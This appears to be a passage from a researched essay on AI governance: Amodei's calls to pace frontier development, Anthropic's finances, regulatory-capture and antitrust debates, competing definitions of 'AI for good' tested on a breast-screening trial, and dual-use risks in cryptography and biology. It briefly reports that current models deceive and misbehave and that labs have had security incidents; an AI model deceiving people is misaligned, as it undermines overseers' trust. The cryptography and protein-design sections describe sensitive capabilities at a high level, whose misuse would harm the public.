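Amodei also explained that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models at the time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any serious degree, so he thought that studying them for such dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in revealing ways, and he thinks another year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a slowdown should produce better alignment methods, and the case for extending it would be much weaker if it produced none.

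His plan had three steps. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which was the only one it could take alone.

When Amodei's essay appeared, Pachocki had already written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the essay's publication. Altman and Amodei took their warnings to the UN later that month, and on 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the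 White House.

The executives renewed their appeals on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would make pacing compulsory. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, under which companies would prove their safeguards before each new step. Hassabis endorsed Burnham's call for a global agreement on human control. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) pointed out that eleven weeks of such appeals had led to no new laws and no real enforcement.

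Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has opposed Amodei all year on China and open-source AI, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips. Those controls reduce Nvidia's sales and slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so each man's position fits his company's interests. Some employees would go further than Amodei. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

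### Does a careful company have to stay at the frontier?

Amodei argues that, despite this danger, Anthropic does more good by building frontier models carefully than by stopping. It can show that safety and commercial success are compatible, he says, and competitors will then copy its methods. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives recruitment as an example. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

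The argument assumes that someone else would build powerful AI anyway. Amodei thinks that stopping is infeasible, and he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. If the assumption is right, a careful company that stops mostly removes its own good influence. The assumption would be doubtful if competitors slowed down whenever the leader did, or if governments reached an agreement they could verify. Anthropic may also be part of the reason its competitors are moving so fast, and Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field".

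A careful company also has to stay careful when doing so hurts its business. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. The most damaging evidence would be Anthropic releasing a model on schedule after it had failed the company's own safety tests. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has had incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, so its precautions have not been enough to prevent them.

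Amodei concedes that a company behind the leaders can also raise other companies' standards, though less powerfully. Leading therefore gives Anthropic only the difference between a leader's influence and a follower's. That difference would be close to zero if the large laboratories copied good practices just as readily from universities or small companies. It would also be small if they matched each new Claude model within weeks but took years to match the safeguards.

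Even a successful race to the top helps only if the leading company's standards are high enough. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks its competitors are being drawn into a faster race as well as a safer one. Serious accidents at companies that had already adopted Anthropic's practices would support his view.

Nobody knows how to weigh all this, since that would require knowing how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive because Anthropic exists, and how much safer they will be. Amodei's reasons seem stronger for staying near the frontier than for leading it, since a company in second place could have much of the influence he describes. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That would reassure outsiders more if they knew which test results would change the company's mind.

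### What it costs to stay there

Anthropic updated its financial figures on 2 November, shortly before it sold shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that its revenue reached $17 billion in the three months to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, and it made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company mainly blamed the high price of computing power bought at short notice. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for the rise in value of its convertible notes, a kind of debt that can turn into shares.

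Anthropic's spending commitments give it an incentive to grow, because it can meet them only if its revenue rises a great deal. It has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70 billion falls due within twelve months, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Four quarters like the latest one would bring in $68 billion, so if revenue stopped growing, the next year's commitments would use up all of it. The full amount would take about thirteen years of revenue.

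A delay of a few weeks, or probably even a few months, would not ruin Anthropic. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its share sale in November raised about $81 billion more and valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. A long delay that competitors did not share would be much harder, because customers can switch to a better or cheaper model. Price cuts and discounts already reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

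A slowdown that applied to everyone might benefit Anthropic, since it could keep its lead more easily if its competitors also had to wait. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic is winning that competition, and he doesn't think the industry should police itself.

Anthropic has also taken some steps that its competitors do not have to match. It delayed training its next model by six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial", and moved more than 100 employees to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). The law that Amodei proposes would make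 every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. This is roughly what the prisoner's dilemma would lead us to expect, since Anthropic will accept a short wait alone and a longer one if its competitors have to wait too.

### Regulatory capture and the antitrust suit

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". The term usually describes a regulator that has come to serve the industry it regulates. Sacks means that large companies want rules they can afford and start-ups can't. A company has to pay for audits and risk assessments however few customers it has, so these costs are hardest for small firms to cover. According to VandeHei and Allen, he thinks the plan "does not work at all" for the many small models that businesses customise for their own use.

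Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about a bill he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would treat a model as frontier if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Sacks thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He has a point about fixed thresholds, because as computing gets cheaper, ordinary companies can afford training runs that once only the leaders could. Congress could raise the threshold over time, or cover only models that exceed it and also have dangerous capabilities. The largest companies would still have duties under either change.

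Amodei has said that Anthropic's support for regulation often brings accusations of this kind. His proposals do include some terms that a company trying to protect itself would probably leave out. He wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than Congress does, and he does not want compliance with a federal law to shield companies from lawsuits. Safety advocates point out that small models can be dangerous, especially when anyone can download and modify them. A law can favour large companies and still make AI safer, so proving that Anthropic would profit from its bill would not show that the bill is bad.

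Sacks's alternative is for the laboratories to slow down on their own. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that in September he told them to do so without asking for anything in return, and argued for disciplining them through product liability rather than a system of government approval. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Liability gives a company a reason to avoid any harm it could pay for. But the attack that Amodei fears could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which may be more than Anthropic has. Because a company can't lose more than it has, liability alone gives it too little reason to prevent the worst accidents.

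AI companies that agree to slow down without the government also take a legal risk. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, claiming that their leaders' support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers then get less for their money. Executives who separately say they favour a slower pace have not necessarily agreed on anything, but a joint schedule for releasing models would be harder to defend.

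Amodei had foreseen the problem in his September essay, where he wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman said that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver. Both can be right, because a company can test its own models more thoroughly without consulting anybody, but it can't arrange for its competitors to do the same without legal risk.

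### Which promises bind a company?

A promise binds a company if somebody else can enforce it, as an investor can enforce a contract or a regulator can enforce a law. The White House accord is voluntary, and the SV Angel letter does not require any particular act. Anthropic's evaluator pledge was more specific, but it was still a promise in an essay. Companies do sometimes keep promises that nobody can enforce, and they sometimes escape ones that looked binding.

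In its 2023 essay, OpenAI said that it had capped the returns its shareholders could earn, to reduce the incentive to risk "deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous", and that its nonprofit parent could override any for-profit interests. Both provisions were part of the company's legal structure. In May 2025 Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but no longer did with many strong competitors. OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares that October. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

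Altman's reason is uncomfortable because OpenAI had adopted the cap partly to weaken the temptation to race, then dropped it once there were more companies to race against. The legal structure still made some difference. OpenAI had to negotiate the change with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who obtained conditions, whereas Google could drop its pledge not to build AI weapons by editing a web page.

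Anthropic has so far kept its September 2026 promise to admit outside evaluators, and Amodei reported by the end of November that they had started work. That is a good sign, but eleven weeks is a short time. The evaluators have yet to face the hardest case, in which they object to a model that the company badly wants to release. Amodei does not think such promises are enough for the industry, and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

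## What can "used for good" mean in concrete terms?

A law, contract or company pledge that required AI to be used for good would have to specify what counts as good, but most people who use the phrase don't. In a literature review on the site of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, researchers found that very few papers define "AI for social good" concisely, and that the definitions are often "broad, aspirational, and hollow". One definition equates social good with human well-being on a large scale, which would cover popular consumer products as well as malaria vaccines.

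### Solving problems without adding new ones

*How to Design AI for Social Good* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) defines AI for social good as AI that people design, develop and deploy in ways that prevent, reduce or solve problems that harm human life or the natural world. The definition also covers AI that enables "socially preferable" or environmentally sustainable developments. A flood warning system fits the first part of the definition. Software that helps a city run its buses where people want to go might fit the second, even if nobody was in danger before.

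A later version of the definition, from the same research group, adds a third part, which is that the project must not introduce new forms of harm or make existing inequalities worse. Floridi and colleagues describe a case that shows why this matters. IBM built software to help doctors treat cancer, but trained it on synthetic data and American medical protocols, which do not apply everywhere. The software made misdiagnoses and recommended the wrong treatments, and doctors rejected it. Because of these results, IBM's project fails the three-part definition despite its good purpose.

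The condition about new harm is difficult to apply, however. Read literally, it disqualifies any project that causes a single new harm, which would rule out almost everything useful. A new ambulance service saves lives, but sooner or later one of its ambulances will hit a pedestrian. If the harm only has to be smaller than the benefit, somebody has to compare the two. Somebody also has to judge what is "socially preferable", because people who drive to work and people who take the bus may prefer different cities.

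### Seven things a designer should consider

Floridi and colleagues also looked at how people build such systems. They studied 27 projects, some successful and some not, and identified seven factors that designers should consider. In plainer words than theirs, the factors are:

- Testable requirements and gradual release. Designers should state what would count as failure, and try the system in small steps. The developers of software for planning patrols against poachers had assumed fairly flat ground, and learned in the field that they were wrong.
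- Protection against manipulation. If a school judges teachers by how many of their pupils the software rates as at risk, a teacher can improve the result by inflating maths grades.
- Respect for the user's choices. One system reminds people with cognitive disabilities to take their medicine, but lets them decline a reminder and repeats it later.
- Clear explanations and an open purpose. Staff at shelters for homeless young people found one system's explanations counter-intuitive, so its designers looked for ideas that the staff already used.
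- Privacy and consent. Researchers who wanted to track hand-washing in hospitals used depth images, which hide people's identities, instead of ordinary video.
- Fairness that fits the situation. Designers should remove information about sex or ethnicity where it is irrelevant and keep it where it matters. A virtual teaching assistant congratulated men who said they were expecting a baby, but ignored women who said the same.
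- Leaving meaning to people. Software can predict from past cases how courts will interpret the word "violation", but judges should remain free to interpret it differently.

A designer may leave out any of these for a clear and morally defensible reason. Floridi and colleagues say the list is not a checklist, and they call it "needlessly reductive" to sort projects into those that are for social good and those that aren't.

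That is a sensible attitude for a designer, who can always improve a project a little more. But a charity deciding whether to pay for the project, or a regulator deciding whether to allow it, needs a yes or a no. The seven factors are most useful to a team that has already decided to build something. Floridi and colleagues deliberately leave open when a team is obliged to build a system or to abandon it.

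### The UN's goals as a benchmark

One way to make "good" more concrete is to use a list of goals that governments have already accepted. In 2015 the members of the United Nations adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending poverty, providing clean water and acting on climate change. The goals are divided into 169 more specific targets. *AI for the Common Good?!* (Berendt, 2018) notes that the organisers of the AI for Good summit in Geneva used these goals to define the summit's purpose. By this definition, a project is good if it helps meet one of the goals.

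Nobody has to settle a theory of the good before using the benchmark, and statisticians already measure progress toward many of its targets. However, it works better for including projects than for excluding them. A program that helps a widower sort and label forty years of family photographs makes no measurable contribution to any of the 17 goals, but it would be odd to say that it does no good.

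Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2020), in *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, tried to count how many of the goals' 169 targets AI could affect. A group of experts looked for published evidence that AI might help or hinder each target and settled the answers by consensus. They concluded that AI could help with 134 targets (79%) and hinder 59 (35%). These add up to 193, so at least 24 targets must be in both groups. One of them is ending extreme poverty. AI can help find poor areas in satellite images, but it may also raise the qualifications people need to get a job.

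These numbers are much weaker evidence than they seem. The experts counted a target if anyone had published evidence of a possible effect on it, whether AI would help one village or a whole continent. They also defined AI very broadly, as any software that can do at least one of several things, such as recognising images or making predictions. Their discussion of energy use includes Bitcoin, which is not AI. A significant fraction of the encouraging studies took place in laboratories, or relied on small datasets and prototypes.

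Vinuesa and colleagues acknowledged much of this and repeated the count, weighting each piece of evidence by how well it suited the question. The share of targets that AI could help fell from 79% to 71%, and the share it could hinder fell from 35% to 23%. The second count may still understate the harms. Vinuesa and colleagues suspect that AI researchers' quantitative methods tilt the evidence toward benefits, since it's usually easier to measure how accurately a program spots an oil spill than how much it changes a society.

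*Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people*, a systematic review of AI uses that people have taken up, linked 44.4% of them directly to the goal on industry, innovation and infrastructure, and 27.2% to the goal on health. It linked none directly to the goals on poverty, clean water or clean energy, yet Vinuesa and colleagues had judged that AI could help with every target under those three goals. Part of the gap comes from counting only direct effects. If a farmer uses a price forecast to sell her grain at a better time, AI may have helped her out of poverty without being counted under that goal. But the gap is a good reason not to treat a list of possible benefits as a prediction.

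### What a person is able to do and be

The UN's goals describe the condition of whole countries, so a project could advance them while making some people's lives much worse. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) starts from the individual instead. It builds on the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who judge how well off people are by what they can do and be.

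London and Heidari put this into a formula, b = f(x; s, c). For an older woman who wants to read novels, the resources, x, include the books in the local library. Her characteristics, c, include her eyesight and ability to read English. The conditions of her society, s, include whether a bus goes to the library and whether anyone objects to her going. The function f is one way of using all this, and b is the resulting combination of things she does and is. The set of all combinations she could choose, Q, is her freedom.

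Some of those combinations are lives that nobody should have to live. London and Heidari therefore define a smaller set, Q\*, which contains only the lives in which she stays above a minimum level in basic capabilities such as bodily health, friendship and control over her surroundings. They then state two conditions that any AI system must meet if its effect on her is to be morally permissible:

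- Q\* must not become empty. She must keep at least one way of living above the minimum.
- For each of the best lives she could have chosen before, she must still have a choice that is at least as good by her own considered values. In symbols, for every b in M(Q, v) there must be some b′ in Q′ such that v(b′) ⪰ v(b). Here v stands for her values, M(Q, v) for the best lives open to her before, and Q′ for her freedom afterwards.

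A system that meets both conditions may still be useless to her. London and Heidari call a benefit weak if it only gives her a new option she likes. Their example is a smart speaker that lets its owner play music without picking up a phone. A benefit is meaningful if it improves her basic capabilities or the best lives she can choose. The same speaker might give a meaningful benefit to someone who cannot use her hands. This distinction is the most useful part of the theory because almost any product gives somebody a weak benefit, and a company can easily describe that as a meaningful one.

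The second condition is very demanding, though. London and Heidari measure a life along several dimensions, such as career and family, and do not let a gain in one make up for a loss in another. A translator who loves her work might lose it because her clients switch to a chatbot. If no other life open to her is as good in every respect, she has been wronged under this condition, even if a million people can now read their doctors' letters. Few governments would accept a rule that gave every such person a veto. But unlike a count of UN targets, the theory shows that she lost something and that the benefits went to other people.

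### Four verdicts on one breast-cancer system

A single example makes these definitions easier to compare. Breast cancer kills about 700,000 women a year, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists examine each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, but several countries struggle to find enough radiologists. Most mammograms show no cancer, so software that could pick out the suspicious ones would save radiologists a lot of work.

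Researchers tested this idea in MASAI, a randomised trial within Sweden's public screening programme. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the software sorted the images by risk. One radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, using the software's findings as an aid. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image without the software.

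*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) brings together the results of a cancer screening trial of 105,934 women. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI, and had 44% less reading to do. Between screenings, another 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. These are often cancers that were too small to see at the earlier screening or that the radiologist missed. The difference between the groups could easily be chance, but the result met the trial's requirement that AI should not do meaningfully worse. In both groups, about 1.5% of women without cancer had a false alarm.

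These are unusually good results for an AI system in medicine. The four definitions still lead to different verdicts on it.

| Definition | Missed cancers | False alarms | Energy use | Who gains access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-part definition | Passes if misses do not rise overall, but fails on a strict reading if the software causes any new ones | Passes, since they did not rise | Fails on a strict reading, since it adds some pollution | Fails if it widens the gap between rich and poor areas |
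| Seven factors of Floridi and colleagues | Passes, since the trial set a requirement that the system could have failed | Passes if women get an explanation they can use | Not covered | Covered mainly as bias in the data |
| UN goals | Passes if fewer women die, which the trial did not measure | Barely counted | Counts against it | Counts for or against it, depending on who is screened |
| London and Heidari | May wrong a woman whose cancer goes unfound because of the software | Allowed if her health and plans recover | Counts only through its effects on people | No benefit to women left out, but no wrong either |

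The definitions differ most on missed cancers. If the software gives a woman's scan a low score, only one radiologist looks at it, and he may miss a tumour that a second would have noticed. This can happen even if the total number of missed cancers falls. Such software makes errors too. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* re-examined the scans of 46 women whose cancers had come to light between screenings. An AI model correctly identified 16 of the cancers and marked the wrong place in 11 cases.

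An official working from the UN's goals would weigh this woman's loss against the larger number of women whose cancers the software helped to find. London and Heidari would not, because if the error leads to her death, Q\* is empty for her, however well everyone else does. But their conditions don't include probabilities. Before the scan, nobody knows which women the software's errors will harm, and each woman's chance of having a cancer found in time is probably better with the software than without it. Most patients would presumably accept that risk. A version of the theory that included probabilities could probably justify using the system for the same reason, although it would need a limit on acceptable risk.

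The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the rate of overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have troubled the patient). The expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is optimistic because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early helps. That inference is reasonable but unconfirmed. A hospital that must decide this year whether to buy the software will not have the figures on deaths, so even a definition of "used for good" based entirely on outcomes has to rely on a prediction.

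False alarms can cause anxiety and lead to unnecessary, invasive and costly procedures, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out. Their rate stayed the same, but if a country uses the time that radiologists save to screen more women, it will have more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how much a particular woman minds two weeks of worry and a needle biopsy. London and Heidari's approach can take her view into account, unlike the UN's goals.

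Whether the software widens access to care depends less on the software itself than on who buys it. A region with too few radiologists might use it to start a screening programme it could not otherwise run. If only wealthy hospitals buy it, it will improve care for women who already had the best. Sánchez found no eligible study of AI-assisted diagnosis from Latin America, where hospitals usually import such tools without testing them on local patients. A benefit measured in Sweden may therefore be smaller or absent in Ecuador.

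### Do we know what is good, and how to get there?

People who promise AI for good assume they know which outcome would be good and how AI would bring it about, but critics doubt that they know either.

Berendt uses the example of illegal drugs to show how hard it can be to define the problem an AI project should solve. Almost everyone agrees that there is a drug problem, but they disagree about what it is. It might be that people take drugs, sell them, commit crimes as users, or die from using them. Some users might think the problem is that there are not enough drugs. A police chief who thinks the problem is dealing could ask for software that predicts where to send patrols. A doctor who thinks the problem is deaths might want software that predicts which users are most likely to overdose. Both could describe their projects as AI for good, even though the patrols might discourage users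 from seeing the doctor.

Agreeing on a good outcome does not settle how to achieve it. Doctors and patients all want correct diagnoses, but giving doctors an accurate AI model may not produce more of them. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4, then an advanced model. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, doctors with access to it scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 is now old, and a single trial with written cases can't show what happens in a busy clinic. But the trial does show that an accurate model does not automatically make its users more accurate, and a better model would not remove the problem if doctors still ignored it when it was right.

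Berendt wants researchers to ask four questions before they start. What is the problem? Who defines it? What role does knowledge play? What are the side effects, including those that build up over time? The question about knowledge matters because many AI projects produce information on the assumption that people will act on it, yet most people with an addiction already know that drugs are bad for them. The question about side effects matters for the police chief's software, which is trained on past arrests and so sends officers to the areas where they made arrests before. They then make more arrests there, which seem to confirm the software's predictions.

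Berendt examined 99 papers, abstracts and slide sets from four conferences on AI or data science for good to find out whether researchers asked such questions. Most of them worked with one social goal and one technical goal, usually taken from the organisation that supplied the data. Only one described an explicit process for letting people with different interests help to define the problem, and only one considered how the people affected might change their behaviour in response and what would follow. The survey was exploratory, and 56 of the 99 contributions came from the UN summit, mostly as slides with little detail. Some teams may have consulted people without mentioning it on their slides, but one in 99 is still very low for a field whose purpose is to help other people.

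Ben Green, who studies the social effects of algorithms, has argued that "good isn't good enough". He thinks that without a definition of "good", computer scientists fall back on knowing a good outcome when they see it. They also tend to make small improvements without asking where a series of them will lead. Software that makes a prison run more smoothly may help its current prisoners but also make it easier for a government to keep locking up people who should not be there. Jared Moore, another critic of the "AI for good" label, has proposed the humbler aim of "AI for not bad".

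Moore's phrase suggests a good reply to some of these objections, which is that we don't need a complete theory of the good to recognise clear harms. People who disagree about almost everything else can agree that nobody should use AI to empty a pensioner's bank account. London and Heidari give this reply a firmer basis. They accept that people in a free society will disagree about what makes a good life, but argue that everyone needs health, safety and some control over their surroundings to pursue whichever life they choose. So people have a reason to protect these things for everyone, even if they never agree about what the things are for.

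The reply works well for fraud, poisoning and other harms that hardly anyone would defend. It helps less when every option does some harm, as with the breast-cancer software, or when someone has to set priorities. A health minister who can fund either a flood warning system or a screening programme can't choose by ruling out the bad one, because neither is bad.

### Do projects with the label deliver?

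Even without a perfect definition, we can ask whether projects that promise social good have helped the people they were meant for. *Funding AI for Good* (Lin, Kawakami and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research found limited evidence of tangible benefits to the intended communities. Many projects end when the researchers publish a paper, and nobody uses the system.

Lin and colleagues suspected that funders are part of the cause. They analysed 35 funding documents, 19 calls for proposals and 16 grant announcements, which together represent about $410 million. The 23 funders, mostly in the United States, included governments, charities and technology companies. Several documents presented AI as the solution before describing the problem. In one call, for example, UNICEF suggested using satellite images to map schools and health centres automatically, but did not make clear who would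 benefit from the maps or why.

Funders also tended to define success as a technical product, such as a working model. Many encouraged applicants to consult the communities concerned, but with a few exceptions they expected this to happen late, when residents could comment on a project but no longer change its purpose. Some of the better documents focused on a well-defined part of a larger problem and acknowledged that AI could do harm.

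Lin and colleagues read only English documents and did not trace what happened to the money. A team can win a grant from a badly written call and still do excellent work. Their study therefore can't show that $410 million was wasted, but it suggests why a project might produce good software that nobody needs.

Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, would drop the label "AI for good". In an interview that the AI Now Institute published before the India AI Impact Summit of 2026, she argued that ending hunger or violence against women takes political will and negotiation, which no technology can supply. She said that building AI for good on biased data and unsolved political problems is like "building a palace with rotting wood". She also thinks the label lets large companies deflect criticism of the harm they do elsewhere. Small groups that build useful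 technology for their own communities rarely call it AI for good, and get little credit.

Birhane is right that AI will not end hunger, but a project can be worthwhile without achieving a whole UN goal. Better crop forecasts could help some families eat, even under a bad government. Her more practical demand is that governments ask for sound evidence of benefits, not just promises, before they adopt a system. The same demand should apply to the small community projects she prefers. They may well be better, but she gives no measurements to show it.

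The Swedish breast-screening trial would meet that demand, at least for finding cancers, and so would a trial of AI that helps doctors spot growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. Sánchez reports that among 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of those examined with AI and 40.4% of the others. But in a separate study, doctors who had got used to such a system found adenomas in 22.4% of patients when they worked without it, down from 28.4% before they started using it. That study compared the same setting at two times, so something else may have caused the drop. If AI caused it, the drop is the sort of slow side effect that Berendt wants researchers to look for.

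Berendt's own example of success is a project on drug overdoses. Researchers used data analysis to show that people who had recently left prison were especially likely to die of an overdose, partly because they had lost their tolerance while inside. The researchers then handed out emergency kits with an antidote and basic instructions, rather than building an app or a prediction system. When they analysed the data again, deaths had fallen significantly. Calling this AI stretches the word, since the fall in deaths was mostly due to the antidote, and the analysts mainly showed where to send it. A funder who wanted a new model at the end of the grant would probably have turned the project down.

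## Can a developer allow the good uses and block the evil ones?

Even with a perfect definition of good uses, AI developers would struggle to block only the bad ones, because people with opposite aims often need the same help. A hospital's security engineer might ask a model to find flaws in login software so that she can repair them, while a thief might ask for the same flaws so that he can steal patients' records. Their requests may be identical, and the difference appears only when one of them acts on the answer.

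A developer could train its model to be bad at finding flaws, but the engineer would lose the model's help too. The developer would like to keep the ability and choose who can use it. How well it can do this depends partly on the subject, as cryptography and biology show.

### Breaking codes in order to protect them

Cryptography is the mathematics of keeping information secret and proving who sent it. Each method depends on a calculation that is easy with the right key and should be impossibly slow without it. Cryptographers test a method by looking for a shortcut, and people trust it if good mathematicians fail to find one for years. Finding a shortcut helps both defenders, who learn that they must replace the method, and attackers, who learn how to defeat it.

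On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, but they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Both also moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. These newer methods rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

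Officials had started to react three days earlier. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, issued a statement with two other US agencies saying they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but expected criminals and hostile states to use such AI eventually. The NSA also told operators of national security systems to list the cryptography they rely on and deal with equipment they cannot update, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

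Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He added that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

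In some ways this is the most favorable case for a dual-use discovery, because the people who made it wanted to repair the damage and a replacement already existed. The cryptographer Matthew Green had similarly commented in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already changing its algorithms (quoted in Willison, 2026). That month Anthropic had announced that its researchers, using Claude Mythos Preview, had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, before any working system depended on it.

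The December discovery is more worrying because people still depend on the algorithms. Upgrading them also doesn't protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded, if the agency could use the weakness to read them later.

The secrecy also creates risks. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian warns that organisations are working from rumours about which algorithms are weak, and that a rushed upgrade could take important systems down. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept them secret in order to exploit them, which nobody without access to classified information can answer. But his question shows that a developer can know who a user is without knowing what the user will do, because the NSA is easy to identify and has reasons both to repair a weakness and to exploit it.

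Anthropic and OpenAI now plan stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. That is sensible, but the companies also point out that people come to trust a cryptographic system because it has survived repeated attempts to break it. A professor testing a cipher and a spy attacking it may ask a model for the same help. Safeguards that stop the spy will probably stop the professor too, unless the company knows who is asking.

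The companies also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument is a good reason not to ban the research, although it also serves the interests of the companies that do it. It is a much weaker reason to offer the capability to every customer, since some adversaries have no comparable model of their own.

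Ordinary software flaws raise the same problem more often. In August 2026, the signatories of an industry letter predicted that AI-driven attacks would become more numerous and more complicated, but said AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Defenders benefit only if they make the repairs, and they have to update every hospital's software because an attacker needs to find only one that is out of date. The NCSC, in *Cyber chief*, blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that uncovers old flaws.

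### From a design to a laboratory

Someone who learns of a software flaw can often act on it with just a computer. In biology, a malicious user still has to make a biological agent and get it to work, so good information is only part of what they need.

Better information has real benefits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, presents evidence that general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In one experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and helped choose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, including at least one for each of the five. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares this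 with 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model.

The GPT-6 models did better when they redesigned parts of existing antibodies, the proteins that the immune system uses to recognise invaders. For six small antibodies, 128 of 182 new sequences (70%) bound to their targets. Many medicines work this way, by binding to a target and blocking a step in a disease. But someone could use the same skill to design proteins that block things patients would not want blocked.

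In an earlier experiment with a biosecurity start-up, OpenAI had GPT-5 improve a standard procedure for copying DNA. After several rounds of tests, the procedure was 79 times more efficient. The improvement saves time for anyone who copies DNA, whatever the DNA is for.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) partly tested, in a real laboratory, how much AI would help a beginner with bad intentions. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience and were given up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, though they worked with a harmless virus. Half could use only the internet, without AI. The others could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off.

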